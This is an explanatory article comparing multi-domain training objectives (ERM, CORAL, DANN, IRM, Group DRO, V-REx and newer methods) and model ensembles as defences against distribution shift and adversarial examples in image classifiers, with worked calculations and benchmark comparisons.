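# Multi-domain training and model ensembles as defences against distribution shift and attack

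## What separates an unfamiliar domain from a deliberate attack?

Multi-domain training and model ensembles are two ways to make a machine-learning model more reliable on inputs unlike its training data. In multi-domain training, developers train one model on data from several sources, such as photographs, paintings and drawings, in the hope that patterns common to all of them will also hold in a new source. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, usually by averaging, so that one model's mistake has less effect.

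Both methods might help with two different problems. Sometimes the data changes without anyone intending to make the model fail, as when a system for reading medical scans moves to another hospital or a driving system is used in snow. Sometimes a person alters an input on purpose to make the model fail. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a thesis that covers both, treats them in separate parts, each with its own methods and tests.

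### Domains, and the practice of holding one out

A domain is a data source with its own distribution of inputs and labels. Photographs and sketches are different domains, as are scans from two different hospitals. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) attributes many failures under shift to spurious correlations, such as a background or texture that goes with the right label in the training data but not elsewhere.

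Domain generalisation means learning from several source domains to do well on a target domain without any training data from it. It is stricter than domain adaptation, where developers have at least unlabelled examples from the target. Developers therefore have to assume that some relation between input and label stays the same across every domain, including the target. This assumption is often reasonable, since a dog has the same label in a photo or a cartoon, but it can fail. In Colored MNIST, a benchmark of artificially coloured handwritten digits, the link between image and label changes from one domain to the next.

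*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, the standard small benchmark. It contains 9,991 photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven categories: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Li and colleagues thought earlier benchmarks, which consisted entirely of photos from different cameras or collections, were too easy. They also wanted a target domain in which images are naturally scarce, such as sketches, which are rarer than photos.

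Researchers test on PACS by leaving one domain out. In the example from the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), they train on photos, art and cartoons and test on sketches. They repeat this until each domain has been the test domain. They also shouldn't use accuracy on the test domain to choose settings such as the learning rate, because that domain would then have influenced the model.

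The plainest way to train is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing the model *f* with the lowest average loss on the training data:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *x* an input, *y* its correct label, and ℓ a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. With several source domains, the simplest approach is to pool them and minimise the same average, but larger domains then count for more. When art is the target, for example, sketches make up about half of the PACS training images and photos only about a fifth, according to the image counts in *Fuse and Attend* (2022). Li and colleagues remove this imbalance by using a separate average for each domain in the objective.

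The table gives the accuracy of ordinary training on all the source domains together, for each choice of target.

| Held-out domain | Images | Li and colleagues | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 1,670 | 87.7% | 97.8% |
| Art painting | 2,048 | 63.3% | 88.1% |
| Cartoon | 2,344 | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| Sketch | 3,929 | 54.1% | 79.1% |

The later figures come from a larger network (ResNet-50 instead of AlexNet) and a different training recipe. Photos are the easiest target in both columns, as expected given that both networks were first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. To measure the size of the shift, Li and colleagues compared these results with the accuracy of models trained and tested within a single domain. Moving to an unseen domain lowered accuracy by 20.2 percentage points on average, against 10.0 on VLCS, an older photo-only benchmark.

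### What an attacker may do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers studying such inputs first fix a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and how much the attacker may change an input.

The usual limit on changes to an image is the ℓ∞ bound, written ε, which caps the change to each pixel value separately. With ε = 8/255, a common choice, the attacker may change every pixel value at once, each by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the allowed set as all valid inputs within distance ε of the original. If the model classifies the original correctly, any input in that set that it misclassifies is an adversarial example.

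The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. White-box attackers know everything about it, while black-box attackers can do little more than send inputs and look at the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between, for instance by knowing the architecture but not the parameters.

In this field, a "targeted attack" is specifically one that forces a wrong class chosen by the attacker, such as making a model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. The wider question of whether a defence holds against people who design inputs to defeat it covers both kinds of attack.

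The ℓ∞ bound is a convention that makes experiments comparable, and real attackers have no reason to respect it. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images. These changes are far larger than 8/255, and some look much like an ordinary distribution shift.

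### Why the direction of a change matters

A small calculation shows what an attacker gains from knowing the model. Take a linear classifier that multiplies each of 1,000 input values by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. Each weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. Suppose an input scores 1, so the answer is "yes". If every input value then changes by 8/255, or about 0.0314, each change moves the score up or down by 0.0314 × 0.05, or about 0.00157.

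If a coin toss decides the direction of each change, most of the effects cancel, and the total change in the score has a standard deviation of √1,000 × 0.00157, or about 0.05. The noise would have to move the score by twenty standard deviations to flip the answer, which in practice never happens.

An attacker who knows the weights can lower every input with a positive weight and raise every input with a negative one. All 1,000 effects then add up instead of cancelling, and the score falls by 1,000 × 0.00157, or about 1.57. This takes the score from 1 to −0.57 and flips the answer, even though no input value has changed by more than it did under the random noise.

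Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, an aligned change of ε per input moves the score by ε*mn*. Random signs move it by about ε*m*√*n* when the weights are of equal size, so the attacker's advantage grows as √*n*, reaching about 32-fold for 1,000 inputs and 55-fold for the 3,072 values of a small colour image. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the change per input that exactly reverses a linear score as twice the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2/50, or 0.04, in the example. Half that change brings the score to zero, so any ε above 0.02 (roughly 5/255) flips the answer.

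The effect is just as large on real data. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it had an error rate of 1.6%. Aligned changes with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

Random noise is a poor model of a new domain, since going from a photo to a sketch changes nearly every pixel by much more than 8/255. But neither noise nor a change of domain depends on the model's weights. The person who drew a sketch knew nothing about the classifier, so the sketches weren't chosen to cause errors, and average accuracy over many of them is a fair measure of the model's performance. An attacker searches for the worst case around each input. A model can classify nearly every image in a domain correctly and still misclassify some input within ε of nearly every one.

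### Searching for the worst case, and training on it

A deep network has no single list of weights to align with, but the gradient of its loss with respect to the input plays the same part: it gives, for each pixel, the direction that makes the loss grow. Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows it in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

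The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point near it, and moves every pixel by a step α in the direction that raises the loss *L* of a network with parameters θ. Despite the method's name, the steps go up the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel that has passed the bound back to it, and the attacker repeats the process with a new gradient computed at the new point. A single full-size step of ε from the original image is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which is the best possible attack on a linear model.

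Adversarial training turns the same search into a defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, observed that ERM often yields models with no resistance to such inputs, and replaced its objective with

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change δ within the bound that increases the loss most for each example from the data distribution *D*. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered examples. If the loss were small at the true maximum for every input, no allowed attack could succeed. PGD only approximates that maximum, so the guarantee depends on how well it searches. Multi-domain training widens the range of data and involves no search against the model. "Domain-adversarial" training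 is a separate method for making a network's internal features look alike across domains.

Training with random noise takes less computation than adversarial training, but it gave little protection against fast-gradient examples when Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits. An ordinary network got 89.4% of these examples wrong. Training with random changes of ±ε to each pixel lowered the figure only to 86.2%, while adversarial training lowered it to 17.9%. We would expect this from the linear example, since random changes hardly ever point in the harmful direction and so the network learns little about it from them.

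This defence adds an attack to every training step, which multiplies the computation, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, the robust models in *VanillaBench* (2026) correctly classify 82–94% of unaltered images and 27–64% of images under attack with ε = 8/255.

### Measuring resistance

Those last percentages are robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under a stated attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) credits Mądry and colleagues with popularising the measure, and researchers now routinely report it alongside clean accuracy. Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on real robustness, because a stronger attack can only lower it.

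Weak attacks had made many defences look good, so Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they maximise. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, and Square Attack searches at random using only the model's output scores. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. The variety matters because one attack can fail where another succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 defence, PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss left an accuracy of 89.48%, while the version with the other loss reduced it to zero. Such a gap is a typical sign of gradient masking, where a defence hides useful gradients from an attack without removing the adversarial examples.

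For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 of them the difference exceeded 10 percentage points. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still calls AutoAttack the de facto standard, but criticises testing at a single perturbation limit ε.

Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, and a fixed set of attacks cannot be more than that. An adaptive attack is a harder test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, making full use of that knowledge and limited only by the threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences this way, even though the original papers had included attempts at adaptive tests. They concluded that nobody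 can automate such attacks, since each defence needs its own.

In a held-out-domain test, the held-out images, such as sketches, exist before the model does, and the test is fair only if the developer has not looked at them. An adaptive attack is designed after the model is built, and a fair test requires the attacker to have full knowledge of the model and its defences.

Attackers without access to the model can instead train a substitute, attack that, and send the result to the real target. This relies on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Goodfellow and colleagues explain transferability by supposing that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights. In the linear example, suppose a second classifier also has 1,000 weights of size 0.05 and a margin of 1, and its weights agree in sign with those of the original on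 a share *p* of the inputs. A change aligned with the original's weights lowers the second score by 1.57 × (2*p* − 1), which flips the answer once *p* passes about 82%. At 50% agreement the change has no effect on the score, so an ensemble's value against attack depends heavily on how different its members are.

A model can be accurate on a new domain and still have almost no resistance to attack. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the source domains of PACS and tested it on the unseen domain. It classified 80.24% of the clean target images correctly, but only 0.34% under AutoAttack with ε = 2/255, a quarter of the bound in the linear example.

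## Does training on several domains beat pooling the data?

Ordinary training on pooled data uses several domains but ignores which domain each example came from. Domain generalisation methods use these domain labels during training, usually through an extra penalty, to discourage the network from relying on patterns that hold in only some domains. When both approaches train on the same images, any difference in accuracy on an unseen domain comes from how the method uses the domain labels.

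Most of these methods treat the network as a feature extractor φ, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a label. In the formulas, *m* is the number of source domains and *R*ₑ is the average loss in domain *e*.

### Aligning the features

CORAL penalises differences between domains in the mean and covariance of the features:

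$$\min_{\phi,w}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\phi) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{i<j}\Big(\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2+\|C_i-C_j\|_F^2\Big)$$

Here μᵢ and *C*ᵢ are the mean and covariance matrix of the features in domain *i*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary training with equal weight on each domain.

DANN, short for domain-adversarial neural network, aims at the same result with a second classifier *c*, which predicts the domain from the features:

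$$\min_{\phi,w}\;\max_{c}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\phi) \;-\; \lambda\, L_{\text{domain}}(c\circ\phi)$$

At each step, training adjusts the domain classifier *c* to predict the domain better and adjusts φ to make that prediction worse, while φ and *w* also learn the task. The "adversary" is this classifier, not an attacker. If training succeeds, the features no longer reveal which domain an image came from.

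Alignment can remove useful information. Suppose 10% of patients in one hospital and 50% in another have a disease, and a feature equals 1 for every ill patient and 0 for every healthy one. The feature predicts the disease perfectly, but CORAL penalises it because its mean is 0.1 in one hospital and 0.5 in the other. Some variants avoid this by comparing features only within each class.

Even a class-by-class penalty can be too strong. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of this penalty on one split of PACS, a benchmark of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy on the unseen domain was 89.2% without the penalty, 91.7% at a weight of 0.01 and 84.1% at a weight of 1. At a weight of 10 it was 16.1%, barely above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven classes, and the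 features contained almost no information about either the domain or the class.

### Requiring one classifier to suit every domain

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows the features to differ between domains. It requires instead that the same classifier on top of them be the best possible one in each domain:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\phi)\;\text{ for every } e$$

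Colored MNIST, a benchmark of artificially coloured digits, illustrates the idea. In one common version, colour agrees with the label for 90% of the digits in one source domain and 80% in the other. A classifier that uses only colour should be more confident in the first domain (odds of 9 to 1) than in the second (4 to 1), so no single colour-only classifier is best in both. If φ drops colour and keeps the digit's shape, one classifier can be best in every domain. Dropping colour matters because colour agrees with the label for only 10% of the digits in the test domain.

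Solving one minimisation inside another is impractical for a deep network, so the usual implementation, IRMv1, adds a penalty that is small when rescaling the classifier's output would not reduce the loss in any domain. This is weaker than IRM's original condition. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that IRMv1 can miss the intended invariance even on very simple problems close to the ones that motivated IRM, and can then do worse than ERM on new domains. It can fail even with unlimited data, and sampling error makes the problem worse.

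The number of domains is another limit. Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), analysed a model in which some features have the same relation to the label in every domain and others, of dimension *d*ₑ, change with the domain. In the linear case, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more than *d*ₑ source domains. With *d*ₑ or fewer, it relies on the changing features, and some predictors that use only those features achieve a lower training loss than the right predictor. The three source domains in a PACS experiment could therefore rule out at most two dimensions of misleading features. In the non-linear case, IRM fails unless the source domains nearly cover the possible ones, in which case ERM would do about as well.

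IRM's condition can also be the wrong one for the data. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2026) argue that when the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, the features should look alike within each class, which is a different condition from IRM's. They count Colored MNIST as such a case. In their test on it, IRM scored 21.3% and ERM 27.2%, although results varied by more than ten points between runs. Their own method, SaCRL, which learns from the data which condition to impose, scored 45.2%. Guessing would score about 50% with two classes of similar size, so relying on colour still lowered even SaCRL's accuracy.

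### Weighing the losses of different domains

Group DRO and V-REx work directly on the domain losses and don't require any particular relation between features. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the largest of the losses:

$$\min_{\phi,w}\;\max_{e}\;R_e(w\circ\phi)$$

In practice, training gives each domain a weight and repeatedly raises the weights of domains with high losses. V-REx, or variance risk extrapolation, adds a penalty for unequal losses to their average:

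$$\min_{\phi,w}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_e R_e(w\circ\phi)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1,\dots,R_m\big)$$

The following invented losses show how the objectives can rank two models differently. Model A is very good on photos and poor on cartoons, while model B is mediocre on everything. V-REx uses β = 5.

| | Photo | Painting | Cartoon | ERM: average | Group DRO: largest | V-REx: average + 5 × variance |
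|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.41 |

Lower is better in every column. Model A has the lower value for ERM with equal-sized domains, and model B has the lower value for the other two. In one round of Group DRO on model A, if each domain's weight grows in proportion to the exponential of its loss, the cartoons' share of the total weight rises from 33% to 44%, so the cartoon loss counts for more in the next update.

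V-REx ranks B above A only if β exceeds about 2.2. If β is too high, V-REx can rank a model above one that does better in every domain. A third model with a loss of 0.65 in every domain would be worse than A on photos, paintings and cartoons, but its losses would have zero variance, so V-REx would rank it above A once β passed 7.5, whereas group DRO would never do so.

Neither objective measures what happens in the target domain. The worst source domain may be nothing like the worst domain the model will meet. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, point out that minimising the worst loss over all possible domains from a finite sample requires assumptions about how domains differ. They propose minimising a quantile instead, such as the loss that a model would stay below in 90% of domains. This makes the degree of caution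 explicit, but estimating such a quantile accurately requires many domains. With only three, the estimate depends mostly on the curve the developer fits to their losses.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

By 2020 researchers had published dozens of methods, but the results were hard to compare because studies used different networks, datasets and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a common testbed, and compared nine algorithms on seven datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and held-out domain, and ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

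No algorithm beat ERM by more than one percentage point on average. With settings chosen on the source domains, ERM averaged 67.0%, CORAL 67.2%, DANN 66.4%, IRM 66.0% and Group DRO 65.5%. The study's ERM also beat the best earlier published averages on four datasets, including 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. The researchers credited a larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning. Their results showed that much of the progress in earlier papers could have come from weak baselines. They did not prove that the specialised methods were useless, since, as the researchers noted, other methods might improve with the same treatment.

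Choosing the settings proved to be a difficult problem in its own right. Every method has some, such as the learning rate or the penalty weight λ, and a developer who lacks data from the target domain can't check which values work there. DomainBed includes three ways of choosing:

- Hold back a fifth of the data in each source domain and choose the model that does best on it. This assumes that the target resembles the sources.
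- Leave out one source domain at a time and choose the settings that work best on the omitted domains. This assumes that the target is another draw from the same population of domains.
- Choose on held-back data from the target domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not regard it as a valid benchmark. They limited it to 20 looks per algorithm.

The choice of selection method can decide the result. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5% with oracle selection, but with selection on the source domains IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. Selection on source data doesn't favour settings that ignore colour, because colour is useful there. With oracle selection, IRM also had a slightly higher average than ERM across seven datasets, 69.2% against 68.9%, but without Colored MNIST its average is lower, at about 69.0% against 70.7%.

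Oracle selection raised ERM's average by 1.9 points, more than any algorithm gained over ERM. Researchers who tune their method on the target domain but copy an ERM result selected on the source domains could therefore report a two-point improvement even if their method is no better than ERM.

*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends oracle selection by arguing that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without first checking it on at least a little target data. That is often true, but anyone with such data could also train on it, so the fair comparison would be with ERM given the same extra examples. The paper also reports results for models selected using source domains. It searched five combinations of settings per algorithm instead of DomainBed's recommended 20 because time and computing power were limited.

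### What newer comparisons add

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues reported results that seem to make the case for ERM much stronger. They averaged ResNet-50 accuracy over PACS, OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles), TerraIncognita (wild animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations) and DomainNet (about 590,000 images in six styles). ERM averaged 59.8%, CORAL 58.1%, and IRM and DANN 52.2% each. The 7.6-point gap between ERM and IRM is far larger than any DomainBed had shown between them.

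Most of the gap is probably an error in the comparison. The table seems to compare ERM on a large network with IRM and DANN on a small one. Nguyen and colleagues describe their baselines as "reported or reproduced" without marking which are which. In *LFME*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reran more than 20 methods with ResNet-18, a smaller network. On each of the four datasets, Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 figures for IRM and DANN are 0.1 to 0.3 points above those ResNet-18 results. Their figure for ERM is about six points above the ResNet-18 result.

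The next table compares averages across the four datasets, calculated from the published results for each. All the results come from models chosen using source-domain data.

| Method | Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, ResNet-50 | Chen and colleagues, ResNet-18 | Chen and colleagues, ResNet-50 | Nguyen and colleagues, listed as ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.4% | 53.6% | 59.1% | 59.8% |
| CORAL | 60.7% | 55.4% | 60.3% | 58.1% |
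| DANN | 59.2% | 52.0% | – | 52.2% |
| IRM | 58.7% | 51.9% | – | 52.2% |
| Group DRO | 57.9% | 52.6% | – | – |
| V-REx | – | 52.8% | – | – |

In the first two columns, where all the methods ran on the same network, IRM is less than two points behind ERM, and most of the difference comes from DomainNet. DANN, Group DRO and V-REx are also slightly behind. CORAL beats ERM in three of the four columns, by 0.3 to 1.8 points, so it may have a small advantage.

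Copied baselines distort comparisons elsewhere too. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) prints copied and rerun results side by side. Its copied ERM averages for OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, 66.5% and 46.1%, match those in *SAND-mask* (2021), including the error margins, so they are at least five years old. In the copied TerraIncognita results, the IB-ERM method scores 56.4%, 10.3 points ahead of ERM. In the paper's own runs, ERM rose to 49.0% and IB-ERM fell to 50.3%, reducing the lead to 1.3 points.

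A better network can help as much as a better training method. The best ResNet-50 result in the table of Nguyen and colleagues is 61.9%, from SAGM, which searches for solutions where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. Plain ERM also reached 61.9% with DeiT-S/16, a small vision transformer with slightly fewer parameters than a ResNet-50. The transformer gained more than five points on OfficeHome and DomainNet but lost five on TerraIncognita. SAGM does not need domain labels, and neither does GENIE, an optimiser that beat established optimisers on five standard datasets in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2025). Averaging a network's weights during training, which also needs no domain labels, gave ERM a larger gain than any objective in the table above.

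Behnam and Wang provide a little evidence that the objectives perform about equally well once developers fine-tune the whole network. In their main experiments they froze a pretrained ResNet-18 and trained only the layers on top. SaCRL averaged 64.3% on PACS, against 62.2% for both ERM and IRM, but they chose SaCRL's penalty weight using the test domain. When they fine-tuned the whole network with photos held out, ERM scored 95.1%, IRM 95.2% and SaCRL 95.0%. Photos were the only target domain in this comparison and are the easiest of the four, so there was little room for a difference. The frozen results are also weak. Chen and colleagues got 79.8% on PACS from ordinary training of a full ResNet-18, about 15 points more than SaCRL got with the frozen one.

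*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) found that the gains of several leading methods often shrank to nearly zero, or became losses, on networks with strong pretrained features. The paper's own method kept an advantage, though researchers usually tune their own method most carefully.

The pattern also appears outside image classification. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tested objectives on motion data from phones, with settings chosen on the source domains. In one of its two test setups, no objective did significantly better than ERM and several did significantly worse. In the other, there were no significant differences. The strongest alternative was ERM++, a refined recipe for ordinary training, which averaged 0.8 points higher than ERM.

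In *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), Group DRO did not protect the worst domain, so it had no gain there that might justify a lower average. Across four held-out domains, its lowest score was 70.0%, compared with 71.1% for ERM and about 73% for CORAL and IRM. Group DRO can only prioritise the worst of the domains it trains on, and that did not carry over to the unseen one.

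### The best case for domain labels

Some newer methods use domain labels more selectively and get better results. The simplest is LFME, by Chen and colleagues, which trains an expert network on each source domain and a main network on all of them. For each image, an added loss term pulls the main network's raw outputs towards the probabilities given by the expert for that image's domain. Developers deploy only the main network. On ResNet-18, LFME raised average accuracy over five datasets from 58.1% to 60.8% and was the only method in the comparison to beat ERM on all five.

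Part of that gain doesn't come from domain information. Chen and colleagues replaced the experts' probabilities with the correct labels, so that the extra loss term no longer used any domain information. On PACS, ERM scored 79.8%, this simplified version 81.4% and the full method 82.4%. On TerraIncognita, the scores were 38.8%, 42.9% and 46.3%. More than half of the improvement came from a general-purpose change to the loss, and the experts added the remaining 1.0 point on PACS and 3.4 points on TerraIncognita. Averaging the experts' outputs directly did worse than pooling the data, scoring 76.9% on PACS.

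Nguyen and colleagues go further and question whether a pattern should have to hold in every domain. If feature 1 always equals the label and feature 2 is noise in two domains, and the roles are reversed in two others, a method that keeps only features reliable in every domain would discard both. They propose sharing patterns within groups of domains instead. Their model, MESSI, is a mixture of six experts, which are small sub-networks on top of a shared feature extractor. A router weights the experts differently for each image. The alignment penalty applies to a pair of domains only to the extent that the router sends their images to the same expert. The model does not need domain labels after training.

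The argument works only if the router can identify an image's group from the image alone. If the noise in the example is a random choice between the same two values as the label, the router can't do this, and no model could be right more than 75% of the time. If the image does reveal its group, a single flexible network could also learn to use the right feature for each group, and so be reliable in all four domains. Separate experts may make this easier to learn, but they are not necessary in principle.

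The measured gains are nevertheless the largest in these comparisons. With the DeiT-S/16 network, MESSI averaged 66.2% over the four datasets, against 61.9% for ERM and 64.2% for GMoE, an earlier mixture of experts. A control experiment on PACS shows where the improvement came from:

| Model (all on DeiT-S/16) | PACS accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM, no experts | 86.2% |
| Mixture of experts, ordinary loss | 89.1% |
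| Mixture of experts, all domains aligned | 87.1% |
| MESSI, alignment within groups | 90.9% |

The experts alone added 2.9 points without using domain labels, and selective alignment added another 1.8. Aligning all the domains scored two points lower than aligning none, which is consistent with DANN's poor results. MESSI takes about 12 times as long to train as ERM with a ResNet-50. A faster version takes four times as long as ERM, but its average of 64.3% is hardly better than GMoE's.

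Group-wise alignment should matter most when there are many domains. The iWildCam dataset contains animal photos, with 243 camera locations in its training set. On photos from unseen cameras, MESSI had a macro F1 score of 33.2 and GMoE had 26.7. Macro F1 gives rare and common species equal weight. Nguyen and colleagues did not include ERM in this test, so their results don't show how much either model gains over simple pooling.

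Set-valued prediction is a different response to the same difficulty. If the same symptoms usually mean one disease in one population and a different disease in another, no single answer is right in both, however good the training. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, let the model return a set of labels, such as both diseases. For a predictor *h* they measure the failure in domain *e* by the label that it misses most often:

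$$\mathcal{L}(h,e)=\max_{y}\;P_e\big[\,y\notin h(X)\;\big|\;Y=y\,\big]$$

The aim is to keep the rate of missed labels below a chosen limit, say 10%, in as many domains as possible, while keeping the sets of predicted labels small. Without the limit on size, the model could return every label every time and never miss one. The result is not comparable with the accuracies above, because a set of three diseases that contains the right one is less useful than a correct diagnosis. The method suits cases where a person or a further test can choose among the remaining options.

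Tsibulsky and colleagues also asked how many source domains it takes before success on all of them says anything about new ones. For linear predictors with two or more input features, no number is enough unless one assumes something about how domains differ. Under one such assumption, that the inputs in each class follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution whose shape is the same in every domain up to scale, the required number grows in proportion to

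$$\frac{k^2\,\big(d+\log(k/\delta)\big)}{\epsilon^2}$$

where *k* is the number of labels, *d* the number of input features, ε the share of new domains in which the predictor may fail, and δ the chance that the guarantee itself is wrong. With two labels, ten features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the expression comes to about 5,500, before an unknown constant factor. This is a worst-case requirement, and real domains may be much kinder, but PACS provides three source domains at a time and DomainNet five.

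## Why does combining models help on an unseen domain, and by how much?

Training objectives that use domain labels are meant to improve what a single network learns. An ensemble keeps the training objective unchanged and averages the outputs of separately trained networks. Because these networks make partly different mistakes, averaging cancels some of the ones that differ, but none that all the networks share.

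### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose *M* networks each predict a number, such as the probability that an image shows a dog. Each prediction has an error with mean zero and variance *v*, and the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors is made up of *M* variances of size *v* and *M*(*M* − 1) covariances of size ρ*v*. Averaging divides the sum by *M*, and so divides its variance by *M*²:

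$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} e_i\Big)=\frac{Mv+M(M-1)\rho v}{M^2}=v\Big(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big)$$

The table gives the variance that remains, as a multiple of *v*.

| Correlation ρ | 1 network | 3 networks | 8 networks | 18 networks | No limit on number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.6 |
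| 0.9 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.9 |

If each network's error has variance *v*, averaging eight networks with independent errors reduces the variance to *v*/8. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 0.65*v*, and adding more networks cannot bring it below 0.6*v*. Three networks with a correlation of 0.3 leave less variance than 18 with a correlation of 0.6, so after the first few members it usually helps more to make the errors less alike than to add members.

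If all the networks share a common error *b*, the expected squared error of their average is *b*² plus the variance above, and averaging doesn't reduce *b*². For example, when *b*² equals *v*, one network has an expected squared error of 2*v*, and the average of eight networks with ρ = 0.6 has 1.65*v*. Averaging therefore reduces the error by 17.5%, compared with 35% without the common error.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, used this decomposition to explain when averaging helps on a new domain. They distinguish diversity shift, where the inputs look different but the rule linking input to label stays the same, from correlation shift, where that rule changes. For an idealised, very wide network, they showed that the variance between training runs grows as the test inputs move away from the training inputs. Training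 constrains the network's outputs less the further the inputs are from the training data, so two networks that agree on photos may disagree on sketches. Averaging should therefore help against diversity shift. Correlation shift mostly adds to the common error, which averaging can't remove.

Results on Colored MNIST, where the colours are misleading, fit this account. ERM scored 10.3% in the test domain and an ensemble of 20 networks scored 9.9%, because all the networks had learned to rely on colour. Using target data to choose a single ERM model raised ERM's accuracy to 21.5%, but the average of all 20 stayed at 9.9%. IRM reached 58.5% when its settings were also chosen using target data.

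The formula describes squared error, and accuracy can behave differently. In a two-class problem, a majority vote of three independent networks that are each right 60% of the time is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

### Networks trained on the same data or on different domains

Developers build a deep ensemble by training one architecture several times on the pooled source data, with different random initial weights and often different settings, and averaging the outputs. In domain generalisation, usually only the final layer's initial weights differ, because every member starts from the same pretrained network. This shared starting point probably makes the members' errors more alike.

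Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Ensemble of Averages*, trained six ResNet-50 networks in this way. Over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet, the ensemble averaged 66.8% accuracy on unseen domains, compared with 64.0% for ERM. The gain ranged from 0.9 points on TerraIncognita to 4.2 on OfficeHome. With an ensemble, the developer also doesn't have to choose one network. Arpit and colleagues found that accuracy on held-back source data poorly predicts which of several independently trained networks will do best on the target.

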